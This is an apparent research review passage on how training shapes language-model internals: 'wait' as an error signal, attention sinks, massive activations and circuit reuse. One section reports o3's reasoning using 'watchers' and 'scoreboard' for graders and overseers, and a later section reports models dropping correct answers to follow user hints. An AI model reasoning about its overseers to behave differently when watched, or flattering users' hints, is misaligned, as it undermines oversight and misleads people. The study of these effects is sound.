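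Reinforcement learning could turn "wait" into a general cue for checking that is no longer tied to errors. Every token in a successful attempt receives the same advantage, so training may reinforce a "wait" that leads to a useful check even when there was no error to find. A second possibility is that "wait" still marks errors and becomes more common because the model gets better at detecting them. A third is that the word is a ritual, like the accidental habits that the psychologist B. F. Skinner observed in pigeons fed regardless of what they did.

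The researchers registered six predictions from grammaticalisation before their main analysis. Three failed, the test of one was inconclusive, and two were not tested. The theory predicted that the standard form "Wait," would spread, but the comma disappeared from most uses. It also predicted that a marker would come to introduce at least 60% of revisions, but the share was only about half. The changes did not all go in one direction either. The word's frequency fell late in RL-Zero, and in another OLMo-3 run, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, the comma became more common again. Kou and colleagues use the theory as a source of predictions and do not claim that reinforcement learning is a form of grammaticalisation.

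The third failed prediction was that "wait" would lose its connection with errors. The test of this prediction also gives the best measurement of how much information the word carries.

### Measuring the signal

For each problem, Kou and colleagues prepared a partial solution with only correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error. Each checkpoint continued both versions, and a program recorded whether a revision marker, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", appeared within two sentences. The hit rate H is the share of flawed versions after which a marker appeared. The false-alarm rate F is the same share for the correct versions. Signal detection theory combines them into two numbers:

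d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. We can imagine that the model has some internal evidence of an error, which varies randomly, and that it writes a marker whenever this evidence exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence with an error and without one. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. When c is lower, the model writes markers more readily.

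For "wait" alone, the base model's hit rate was 47.1% and its false-alarm rate was 19.9%. These correspond to z values of −0.073 and −0.845, so

d′ = −0.073 + 0.845 ≈ 0.77

c = −½ · (−0.073 − 0.845) ≈ 0.46

The main test counted any revision marker. Its hit rates (H) follow from d′ and the false-alarm rates (F), because z(H) = d′ + z(F). For the base model, z(H) = 0.57 − 0.39 = 0.18, which is a hit rate of about 57%.

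| Word counted | Checkpoint | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any revision marker | Base | about 57% | 34.7% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Any revision marker | Final | about 78% | 37.8% | 1.09 | −0.24 |
| "Wait" only | Base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| "Wait" only | Final | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

False alarms increased, as bleaching predicts, but hits increased much more, so the markers became better at distinguishing errors from correct steps. Suppose one step in ten is wrong. When "wait" follows a step, the chance that the step is wrong is 21% for the base model and 24% for the final model. When it doesn't, the chance falls from 7% to 4%. Most uses of "wait" would still be false alarms, but its absence would be considerably stronger evidence that a step is correct.

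Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. When it followed fine-tuning in OLMo-3 models, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from a single training run, and the test covers only inserted arithmetic errors.

A rise in d′ is evidence that "wait" has become a better signal of errors, but it does not show that later computation uses the signal, because the test measures only how errors affect the word. RL-Zero may have improved the model's ability to detect errors, with "wait" merely reflecting this. The model could then correct errors by attending directly to the faulty step, and its corrections would be just as good without the word. Lowe and colleagues' agents also produced informative messages that hardly affected other agents.

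### Whether later text responds to the word

Kou and colleagues tried to test this directly. They chose places where a model had just written a correct step and continued without revising it. At each place, they inserted "Wait," or the neutral word "Next," and let different checkpoints continue the text. Another language model, which did not see the inserted word, judged whether each continuation revised the correct step.

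According to this judge, the base model revised the step in 11.7% of continuations after "Wait," and 5.0% after "Next,". For the final RL-Zero checkpoint, the figures were 20.8% and 5.5%. If these labels were correct, training more than doubled the extra effect of "Wait," over "Next,", as the signalling account would predict.

The judge's labels were unreliable, though. In a sample of 40 continuations that people also labelled, the judge found only 26.8% of the revisions that people saw. A separate program looked for changed numbers and found no clear difference between "Wait," and "Next,". But another language model checked 50 of the changes the program flagged and confirmed only five. The experiment therefore does not show whether training strengthened the response to "wait".

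Some of the models' response to "Wait," probably came from ordinary English. In the judge's labels, "Hold on," had about the same effect, so the models seemed to respond to the meaning of the phrase. The effect was even larger in the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which never writes "wait". Its share of continuations with revisions was 36.2 percentage points higher after "Wait," than after "Next,". If that is right, models responded to the word before they developed the habit of writing it. A word such as "marinade" has no familiar meaning that would prompt a model to check its work, so training would have to create both the signal and the response to it.

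An unreliable judge can also reverse a trend. A panel of people labelled 60 sentences from the base model and a late RL-Zero checkpoint for the researchers, without knowing which model had written each one.

| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions, base model | Revisions, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second judge (gpt-oss-20b) | 1.5% | 12.9% |

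The first judge agreed with people fairly well on individual sentences, but it greatly overcounted revisions in the base model's text. The human labels suggest that revision became more common along with "wait", whereas the judge's labels would have shown revision becoming rarer, making the word look like an empty habit. The size of the increase in revision is very uncertain because the sample was only 60 sentences, and the 95% interval for the later figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%.

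### A "wait" that training erased

In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a model to write "wait" and then tested whether it would keep using the word after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 512 short, correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. The researchers predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word more common. After 400 steps of GRPO, however, the word did not appear once in more than 3 million tokens, while accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

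"Wait" nearly disappeared during reinforcement learning even when Kou and colleagues raised the limit on response length from 3,072 tokens to 8,192. The lower limit might have explained the loss, because 48.4% of responses reached it before reinforcement learning and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter text. Under that limit, the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. Under the higher limit, "wait" fell from 7.45 occurrences per 1,000 tokens to fewer than 0.01 among responses that finished, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. Kou and colleagues conclude that training penalised the word itself.

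A comparison with "Next," complicates this conclusion. When the fine-tuning solutions used "Next," instead of "Wait,", reinforcement learning under the shorter limit also removed about 88% of those openers. Training may therefore have partly discouraged the whole style of the solutions. But in the runs that lost "Wait,", "Next," became almost five times as common, so training was not removing every such opener.

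If a word makes no difference to the reward, training on average pushes it neither up nor down, so the added word's complete disappearance suggests that it lowered the reward or shared weights with something that did. Repetition is one possible cause, since about 15% of the fine-tuned model's responses had become stuck in loops. The added word may also have had little function, because the solutions used it only to open sentences. OLMo-3 learned "wait" from a much larger body of reasoning, where it often introduced a real second thought. This could explain why "wait" survived in OLMo-3, but the base models and training recipes also differed.

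The erasure of "wait" shows that a model can lose a word it used often while improving greatly. Other models may have learned to check their work when they write "wait", so the word could still be useful in them.

### New meanings in o3's reasoning

"Wait" kept roughly its ordinary meaning throughout, but some words in o3's reasoning changed meaning more noticeably. As capabilities training continued, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred more often to a grader or overseer. In their analysis for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured this in five test scenarios by recording how often each of these words, along with "reward", referred to something outside the scenario's story. In a story about a game, for example, "scoreboard" could mean the players' scores or whatever was grading the model.

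By the late checkpoints, a reader who saw "scoreboard" could be more confident that the model was reasoning about how someone would grade it. The word had become more informative about the subject of the reasoning, much as "wait" had become more informative about errors.

The words' meanings may have changed less than this suggests, because the model also reasoned more about grading and oversight. Even a word with a fixed range of meanings would refer to graders more often if the model thought about them more. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare uses of the same word in passages about the same subject from early and late checkpoints. If "scoreboard" still meant a grader more often in the later passages, the word's meaning would have changed.

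The name "Redwood" also seems to have taken on a broad meaning. The evaluation group METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed METR's evaluations to other organisations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya reply that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, "Redwood" appeared even more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. This resembles the flawed codes in signalling games, where one signal stands for several states. However, they did not track the name's meaning across checkpoints, as they did for "scoreboard".

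None of these observations shows that o3 reasoned better because it used the words. Nobody has replaced "scoreboard" with "grader" in its reasoning to see whether what follows changes. An informal experiment with the stranger words even gives evidence against a benefit. When one user put words such as "disclaim", "marinade" and "illusions" into a request, o3 ignored them and did the task, but when the user replaced them with other random tokens, o3 remarked on the nonsense and the tokens visibly influenced its output. The model may have learned to disregard its own odd words, although it could treat them differently in a user's request than in its own reasoning.

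## Attention sinks and the uses networks find for them

Some unintended patterns, such as attention sinks, never appear in a model's text. An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the model's attention went to the start token, which carries no information about the prompt. Sinks are easier to study than o3's vocabulary because they also occur in small open models, so researchers can find out when they form during training and can train similar models without them.

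### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. At every position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at position i and the key at an earlier position j give a score, s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs a weighted sum of the values:

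a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

o_i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j

The sums cover position i and everything before it. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when none of these positions holds relevant information. If it spread the weight evenly, it would add an average of irrelevant values to position i.

If a head gives the first token a score of 10 and each of 999 other tokens a score of 0, the first token receives 22,026 / (22,026 + 999), or about 96% of the weight, since exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(0) is 1. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head is almost switched off, because it outputs only about 4% of what it would have output by averaging the other 999.

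Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start token, whose value vector is the smallest in their example. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but, on Wikipedia text, attends mostly to the first token.

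The first token suits the role of attention sink because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself, so its internal vectors do not depend on the rest of the text. It also does not need a particular meaning. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads met this condition on natural text and 91% on random tokens. None did when the text was a single token repeated, because every position then had the same internal vectors and the attention was spread across them.

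For some tasks, softmax makes a sink unavoidable. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any single softmax layer that does this accurately enough must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. If it put substantial weight on ordinary tokens at those positions, their values would have to be nearly zero for the output to be zero, and the layer could not then output their average at the trigger. A layer using ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't require the weights to add up to 1, can solve the task without a sink.

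The theorem does not prove that language models must have sinks, because a real head does not need to output exactly zero. Also, not every heavily attended token switches a head off. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes the sinks that do from "broadcast" sinks, whose value vectors remain large and supply information to many other positions. Measuring the size of the value vector helps to tell the two types apart.

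### When sinks form and what prevents them

Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million weights for 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and strengthened as training continued. They appeared later and were weaker when the learning rate was lower. They did not form when the researchers used much less training data or let each token attend only to a small window of recent text.

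The researchers also changed the attention operation itself. In the table, an "added sink" is an extra item that every head can attend to. The sigmoid function converts each score into a weight between 0 and 1, independently of the other scores.

| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the added item | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
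| Softmax with a learnable extra token | 0.0% | 74.1% | 3.72 |
| Softmax with a learnable key whose value is zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to add up to 1 | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, no rescaling | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |

Sinks therefore depend on the requirement that the weights add up to 1. The learnable key has a value of zero, so a head that attends to it receives nothing, yet most heads did so. When Gu and colleagues replaced the zero value with a large enough fixed vector, the heads stopped using the key and the sink returned to the first token. This is what one would expect if training favoured sinks as a way to limit a head's output.

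The learnable extra token resembles a register, a token that developers add to give heads somewhere to direct spare attention. Guo and colleagues note that other researchers proposed such tokens for image models, where sinks had made attention maps harder to interpret. A register moves the sink but doesn't eliminate it, and the model can come to depend on the register. Gu and colleagues found that removing the extra token after training made their model much worse.

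Guo and colleagues studied how a sink grows, using a task in which the model predicts the next character in a sequence. Each character is usually drawn according to how often it follows the previous one in Shakespeare. After certain trigger characters, the model must instead copy the character that came before the trigger. In a one-layer model, the attention head learned the copying and the rest of the layer learned the frequencies. After ordinary characters, the head's output could only worsen an already good prediction.

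Attention to the start token began to rise as the model learned to copy. Two changes then reinforced each other. Because the start token had a small value vector, shifting weight to it quietened the head. Once it received most of the weight, whatever remained in its value vector disturbed the prediction, so training made the vector smaller still. In a simplified version of the model, the start token's score grows with training time t as

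α(t) ≈ ½ ln t

Because softmax takes the exponential of the score, the ratio of the start token's weight to another token's grows roughly as √t. Each increase improves the prediction less than the last, which explains why the sink kept growing long after the model had almost stopped making avoidable errors. With ReLU attention, the model learned the task without developing a sink.

### Keeping tokens distinct

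Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks have a wider function. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their internal vectors so similar that the model loses information. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing. They derive a limit on how strongly a small change to token i can affect token j after L layers:

effect ≤ C^L · Σ_paths (w_1 · w_2 · … · w_L)

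Here each path is a route from i to j through the layers, the w's are the combined attention weights along it, and C limits how much one layer can amplify a change. Attention that goes to a sink cannot strengthen the routes between other tokens.

"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" proposes that attention sinks limit how much information mixes between tokens. The paper tests this by changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the start token was removed. But Gemma was trained with a start token, so removing it may have caused some of the spread by disrupting the model more generally.

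The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the start token an average attention weight above 0.8 was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. In models with about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and became more common with longer texts.

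In a larger experiment, by contrast, text length had little effect on attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. As the maximum length rose from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the share of heads with sinks stayed between 42% and 46%. When the training loss excluded the first 1,024 positions, the share fell to 13%. Perplexity remained at 10.1, meaning the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10.1 equally likely tokens.

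Models trained only to predict at later positions predicted well in long texts with few sinks, so sinks cannot be the only way to prevent over-mixing. If long texts made sinks necessary, these models should have needed them most. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction by letting a head ignore distant tokens. This does not fully explain why heads would need sinks less at later positions, where nearby text still matters.

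### Taking sinks away

Removing a sink from a trained model can severely damage it, as happened when Barbero and colleagues removed the start token from a model that had always seen it first. The share of that model's heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero. In another of their models, which had not learned to expect the start token in a fixed place, removing it lowered the share only from 83% to 50% and raised the loss by just 0.01. The remaining sinks had formed on whatever token now came first.

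The same kind of substitution probably explains why Llama-3.1-8B lost so little performance when Peng and colleagues removed its start token. Sun and colleagues found that in the closely related Llama 3 8B, 99.8% of vocabulary tokens produce the internal state associated with sinks when they come first. Removing the start token therefore need not remove the sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that eliminating sinks completely made models worse, while weakening them moderately improved results. This suggests that trained models may need their sinks, but not at full strength.

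Training without sinks is a different matter. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave each head a gate, which multiplies its output by numbers between 0 and 1 calculated from the current position:

gated output = output × sigmoid(X · W)

X is the vector entering the attention layer at that position, and W contains learned weights. A head can now switch itself off directly. The table shows results for models with 15 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens.

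| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, average across layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On the values, before the head combines them | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| On the output, same setting for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On the output, never below one half | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

When the gate could close, the sink nearly disappeared and perplexity improved. This does not show that the sink had been harming the model, because a gate that could not close below one half left the sink almost intact and still produced nearly half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the extra non-linearity that a gate adds, which lets the layer compute more kinds of functions. In Sun and colleagues' models, similar gates reduced the share of heads with sinks from 46%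 to about 5% but hardly changed perplexity.

Sinks may hurt performance when developers extend a model to longer texts than it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues tested their gated and ungated models on RULER, a test of long-text abilities. The two scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, but after both were extended to 128,000, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the sink could not adapt to the change without further training. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that newer models use different designs and much longer texts.

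These experiments come close to testing whether sinks benefit a model, but a gate both removes the need for a sink and gives the model another way to switch heads off. The results show that a model gains little or nothing from sinks when it has an alternative, but not how well an ordinary softmax model would perform if training blocked its sinks and put nothing in their place. Ran-Milo's theorem suggests that some heads would then work less well. The benefit would come from being able to switch heads off, and a sink is one way to do that.

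### Massive activations

Sinks usually occur with massive activations, which are extremely large numbers in a few components of a token's internal vector. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues examined, one or two early layers produce these activations, later layers carry them forward, and layers near the end cancel them.

These large numbers can help to create a sink because of normalisation, a step that rescales each vector before it enters an attention layer:

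RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of components and ‖h‖ is the vector's length. Normalisation leaves a vector of 4,096 ones unchanged. If one component is 3,000 instead, normalisation reduces it to about 64 and the others to about 0.02. This nearly erases whatever distinguished the token from others. The token then has almost the same key in every text, so heads can learn queries that reliably match it.

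Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks and massive activations need each other by training models with different designs.

| Training setup | Heads with sinks | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Normalising each block's output, and only queries and keys at its input | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Squashing each component separately instead of normalising | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
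| Standard design, loss counted only from position 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |

The second and third models had many sinks without massive activations, while the fourth had enormous activations but few sinks, so neither pattern requires the other. Models can also do without either one without clearly raising perplexity. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations are by-products of the standard design, and that models use them to make sinks but do not need them.

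*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues instead that sinks result from massive activations rather than from softmax. Its evidence is that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the activations begin. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that the activations begin two layers before the sinks in GPT-2 and one layer before in Pythia, but in the same layer in Llama.

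The two views conflict less if one separates what a finished model uses from what training requires. When Guo and colleagues disabled the first layer of a small trained model, its massive activations and the next layer's sink both disappeared. That model depended on the first layer's output to make its sink, but a model trained under a different design can make one in another way.

### Were sinks ever useless?

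If sinks were co-opted, they should have existed for a time without a function. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked them across checkpoints of three models with about a billion active weights each. In OLMo 1B, no heads qualified as sinks after 52 billion tokens of training, 7% did after 117 billion and 70% after 264 billion. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier, had already formed by 23 billion tokens. In OLMoE, which has a different design, induction heads formed by 20 billion tokens, while sinks reached half of all heads only at 419 billion.

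This gap shows that models acquired a useful ability long before most of their sinks. OLMo 1B had hardly any sinks during the gap, so this was not a time when sinks existed without a use.

Xu also found that once a head became a sink, it remained one. Some of these heads had earlier been induction heads. In Pythia 1B, disabling three such heads soon after they formed lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training they had become sinks, and disabling them made no clear difference. For copying, these heads look more like remnants of an earlier function than by-products that gained a use.

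Their sinks could still have been useful. Xu disabled a head by setting its output to zero, which is almost what a sink with a small value vector already does. A test of the sink itself would leave the head on but block its attention to the first token, so that the weight had to go to other tokens. If this did no harm at an early checkpoint but raised the loss at a later one, the sink would have acquired a function in between. None of these studies ran that test across checkpoints.

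The limited evidence available suggests that sinks are useful from the beginning. In Guo and colleagues' task, the sink began to grow when the head started producing output that the model sometimes needed to suppress. In Gould and Vrba's terms, such a sink is an adaptation, since training favoured it for its current role, but it is still an artefact because nobody intended it.

Usefulness may not explain every sink. When Gu and colleagues increased weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of heads with sinks rose from 18% to 41%, but the loss worsened from 3.73 to 3.80. Some of the additional sinks could be by-products of weight decay.

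The first position is a better candidate for a spandrel. Because tokens can attend only backwards, the first token is visible to all the others and unaffected by them. Developers did not choose this arrangement to give heads an off switch, but heads learn to use it as one during training. This by-product, though, comes from the network's design and not from an earlier stage of training.

Massive activations could have become useful during training if they formed first and heads then learned to use them. Guo and colleagues found that the activations depended partly on the training algorithm. In a three-layer model, they appeared with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but not with plain gradient descent. This is consistent with the activations starting as a by-product, but it does not show that they formed before heads used them. Massive activations also begin a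 layer or two before sinks, but that is their order within a finished network, not their order in training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked both across checkpoints of a model with the architecture of Pythia-410M. Both emerged during training, and a gate weakened both, but the experiment did not test whether the activations were present before any head used them.

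## How later training reuses circuits and features already present

Filler tokens can help a model by giving it more positions at which to compute, and repeated words can help by carrying information. Later training may also connect an existing circuit or feature to a new task, which should take fewer changes than building a new one.

A circuit is a group of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out one computation. A feature direction is a direction in the space of a layer's internal vectors, and the further a vector points that way, the more strongly the network represents some property, such as uncertainty. To find such a direction, researchers often subtract one average from another:

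v = (average vector where the property is present) − (average vector in a comparison set)

Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the internal vector h while the model writes:

h_new = h + α · v

If the output changes in the expected way, later layers respond to the direction.

Training can reuse a component that already had a role by giving it a new one, as evolution did with feathers. The phase hypothesis instead requires training to co-opt a by-product that did nothing before, as Gould and Vrba proposed for the hyena. A component that existed before a new behaviour could fit either description, so its early presence alone does not show that it was ever useless.

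### Why an existing part is easier to use

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, model a circuit as several parts that must all be right at once. Their model uses vectors, but single numbers show the idea. Suppose three parts have strengths a, b and c, and the circuit works when their product is 1:

error = (1 − a·b·c)²

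push on a = 2·b·c·(1 − a·b·c)

If all three strengths start at 0.1, the push on a is about 0.02. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the push is 1.8, or 90 times as large. The model therefore learns a missing part much faster when the parts it works with are already in place.

The formula does not depend on how b and c reached their values, so a by-product would work as well as a part that had an earlier function. But the by-product would have to happen to compute something the new task needs. It would also have to survive until training on that task begins, and weight decay tends to shrink weights that do nothing to reduce the error. Reuse of parts with an earlier function should therefore be more common than co-option of by-products, although the same process allows both.

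### Two strategies that share a layer

Singh and colleagues observed this kind of sharing in small attention-only transformers with two layers. Each training sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third picture that the model had to label. The third picture always showed the same character as one of the first two, usually in a different drawing. Each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training.

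A model can solve this task by in-context learning, finding the matching picture in the sequence and copying its label. It can also learn each character's label, then find that label in the sequence and copy it. Singh and colleagues call this second method "context-constrained in-weights learning" (the "memory strategy" below). To tell which strategy a model was using, they swapped the two labels in the sequence. A model using in-context learning then gives the swapped label, while one using the memory strategy gives the original.

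The heads in the second layer formed first, and in-context learning soon dominated. It coexisted with the memory strategy between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, after which the memory strategy took over. The second layer copied labels under both strategies, but the first layer's heads stopped linking each label to the picture before it and instead attended to the label itself.

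To test this account, the researchers replaced the second layer of each saved checkpoint with the one from the end of training. Except for those from the initial period, the checkpoints behaved much as they had before. When the researchers froze the first layer at one checkpoint, the model's behaviour stopped changing after that. The switch between strategies had therefore happened in the first layer.

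Sharing the second layer also made in-context learning easier to acquire. On data where only in-context learning could work, a new model made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a model that was using the memory strategy by the end of training. But that model had used in-context learning earlier, which could have shaped the layer, so they repeated the test with a model trained only on data that ruled out in-context learning. Its second layer still helped if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences, but not much earlier or later. The late versions had probably become too specialised.

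Singh and colleagues call this relationship "coopetition" because the strategies compete for the first layer and share the second. However, the memory strategy could develop without in-context learning. When the researchers prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token throughout training, in-context learning never appeared, but the memory strategy developed on almost the same schedule.

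The final model, which had two layers, also came to depend on a connection that the memory strategy did not require. Removing the first layer's contribution to the values in the second layer lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 59.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A model with only one layer, which cannot have this connection, learned the strategy just as well.

These experiments support the view that later training reuses existing circuits. The second-layer heads copied labels from the time they formed, so they were never observed without a function.

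### New connections to unchanged heads

Training can reuse an attention head in a pretrained model without changing it. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) froze part of Google's Gemma 4 31B and trained only thin layers that carried non-text data in and out. Four of the 192 frozen heads both copied words in English text and mattered for tasks on strings of bits, such as copying or adding them. In a robot simulation, switching off one of the four reduced the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while switching off another head in the same layer for comparison reduced it to 46.7%.

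Bektursun calls this exaptation. It counts as reuse because the heads already copied text. The evidence for these particular heads is limited. The four alone were not enough for any of the tasks, and in the layer used for the robot, heads that copied text more strongly were not generally more important.

Ordinary training can reuse heads in a similar way, and the result may be an artefact. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models abandon correct answers when a prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B." They identified eight heads in each of several models and reset the heads' outputs to their values without the hint. In three of the five models tested, this reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for random sets of heads.

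Most of the pretrained models already followed such hints in plain text. They seldom did so in chat format, partly because they could barely answer questions in that format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. The resulting model followed hints in chat at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. It was still less capable, answering 48% to 54% of questions correctly without a hint, compared with 73% for the other version.

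The heads appear to have changed little. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into an assistant model, it followed hints almost as often as before. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, the researchers took the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and swapped their attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that read the hint. When the hint was a suggested answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

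Later training thus seems to have mainly changed the inputs to these heads. Giving in to hints in chat is a by-product of assistant training, but the heads that produce this behaviour already had a function, so this is also a case of reuse. The evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, and the same heads played only a modest role in free-form answers.

### A direction that triggers backtracking

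Reasoning models often backtrack, dropping a line of reasoning or a proposed answer to try something else. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the origin of this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by distillation, fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning generated by R1.

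The researchers had the distilled model work through 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the distilled model backtracked. Both models then processed the same text. For each model, the researchers averaged the layer 10 vectors from shortly before backtracking began and subtracted the average over a wider set of positions. The best window ran from 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking, which usually covered the start of the preceding sentence. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

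| Source of the direction | Added to the distilled model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | More backtracking words | No backtracking |
| Distilled model | More backtracking words | No backtracking |

The base model's direction induced backtracking in the distilled model about as well as the distilled model's own direction did. Directions taken from other kinds of reasoning had much less effect, although random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common. Later layers must have turned the base model's direction into backtracking, because it did not simply raise the probability of words such as "wait" at the output.

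The measure of success was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", and steering made this measure less reliable. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences flagged by keyword as backtracking without steering, but 48% under strong steering, so some of the added words may not have accompanied actual backtracking. The direction was also active throughout ordinary text and did not reliably indicate when the model would backtrack, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

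Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation. Their evidence supports this for one model, but they did not establish what the representation did in the base model, so this could be either reuse or co-option. They suggest that it encodes a more abstract concept that the base and fine-tuned models use differently.

Confidence may be one feature that later training reuses. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) interrupted three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models whenever they proposed an answer and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 9. They found one latent direction that separated high ratings from low ones, and another that separated a model's final proposal from earlier proposals it went on to reconsider. They then steered the models both ways along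 each direction and measured the difference.

| Model | Direction | Change in probability of a backtracking word | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.585 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Final answer | 0.556 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 0.645 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Final answer | 0.641 | 1.2 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Confidence | 0.744 | 6.1 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Final answer | 0.814 | 0.6 |

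The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the direction taken from the models' final answers, but the final-answer direction had much less effect on stated confidence. Steering towards confidence after a proposed answer shortened responses by about 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Without steering, stated confidence only weakly predicted whether a model would stop, with a correlation of 0.22 within a response.

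If Ward and colleagues' direction also represents confidence, reuse is the more likely explanation. Representing doubt can help a base model predict human writing, because people who sound unsure often correct themselves. But Cheng and colleagues took their directions from finished reasoning models, so their results do not show what the base models represented.

### How much the base model supplies

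The training method seems to affect how much a reasoning model can reuse. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built hybrids from nine pairs of base and reasoning models. The base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. When the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's internal activity determines which kind of step is due, such as checking a result. The hybrid then steers the base model with a vector trained to produce that kind of step.

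The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap the hybrid closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

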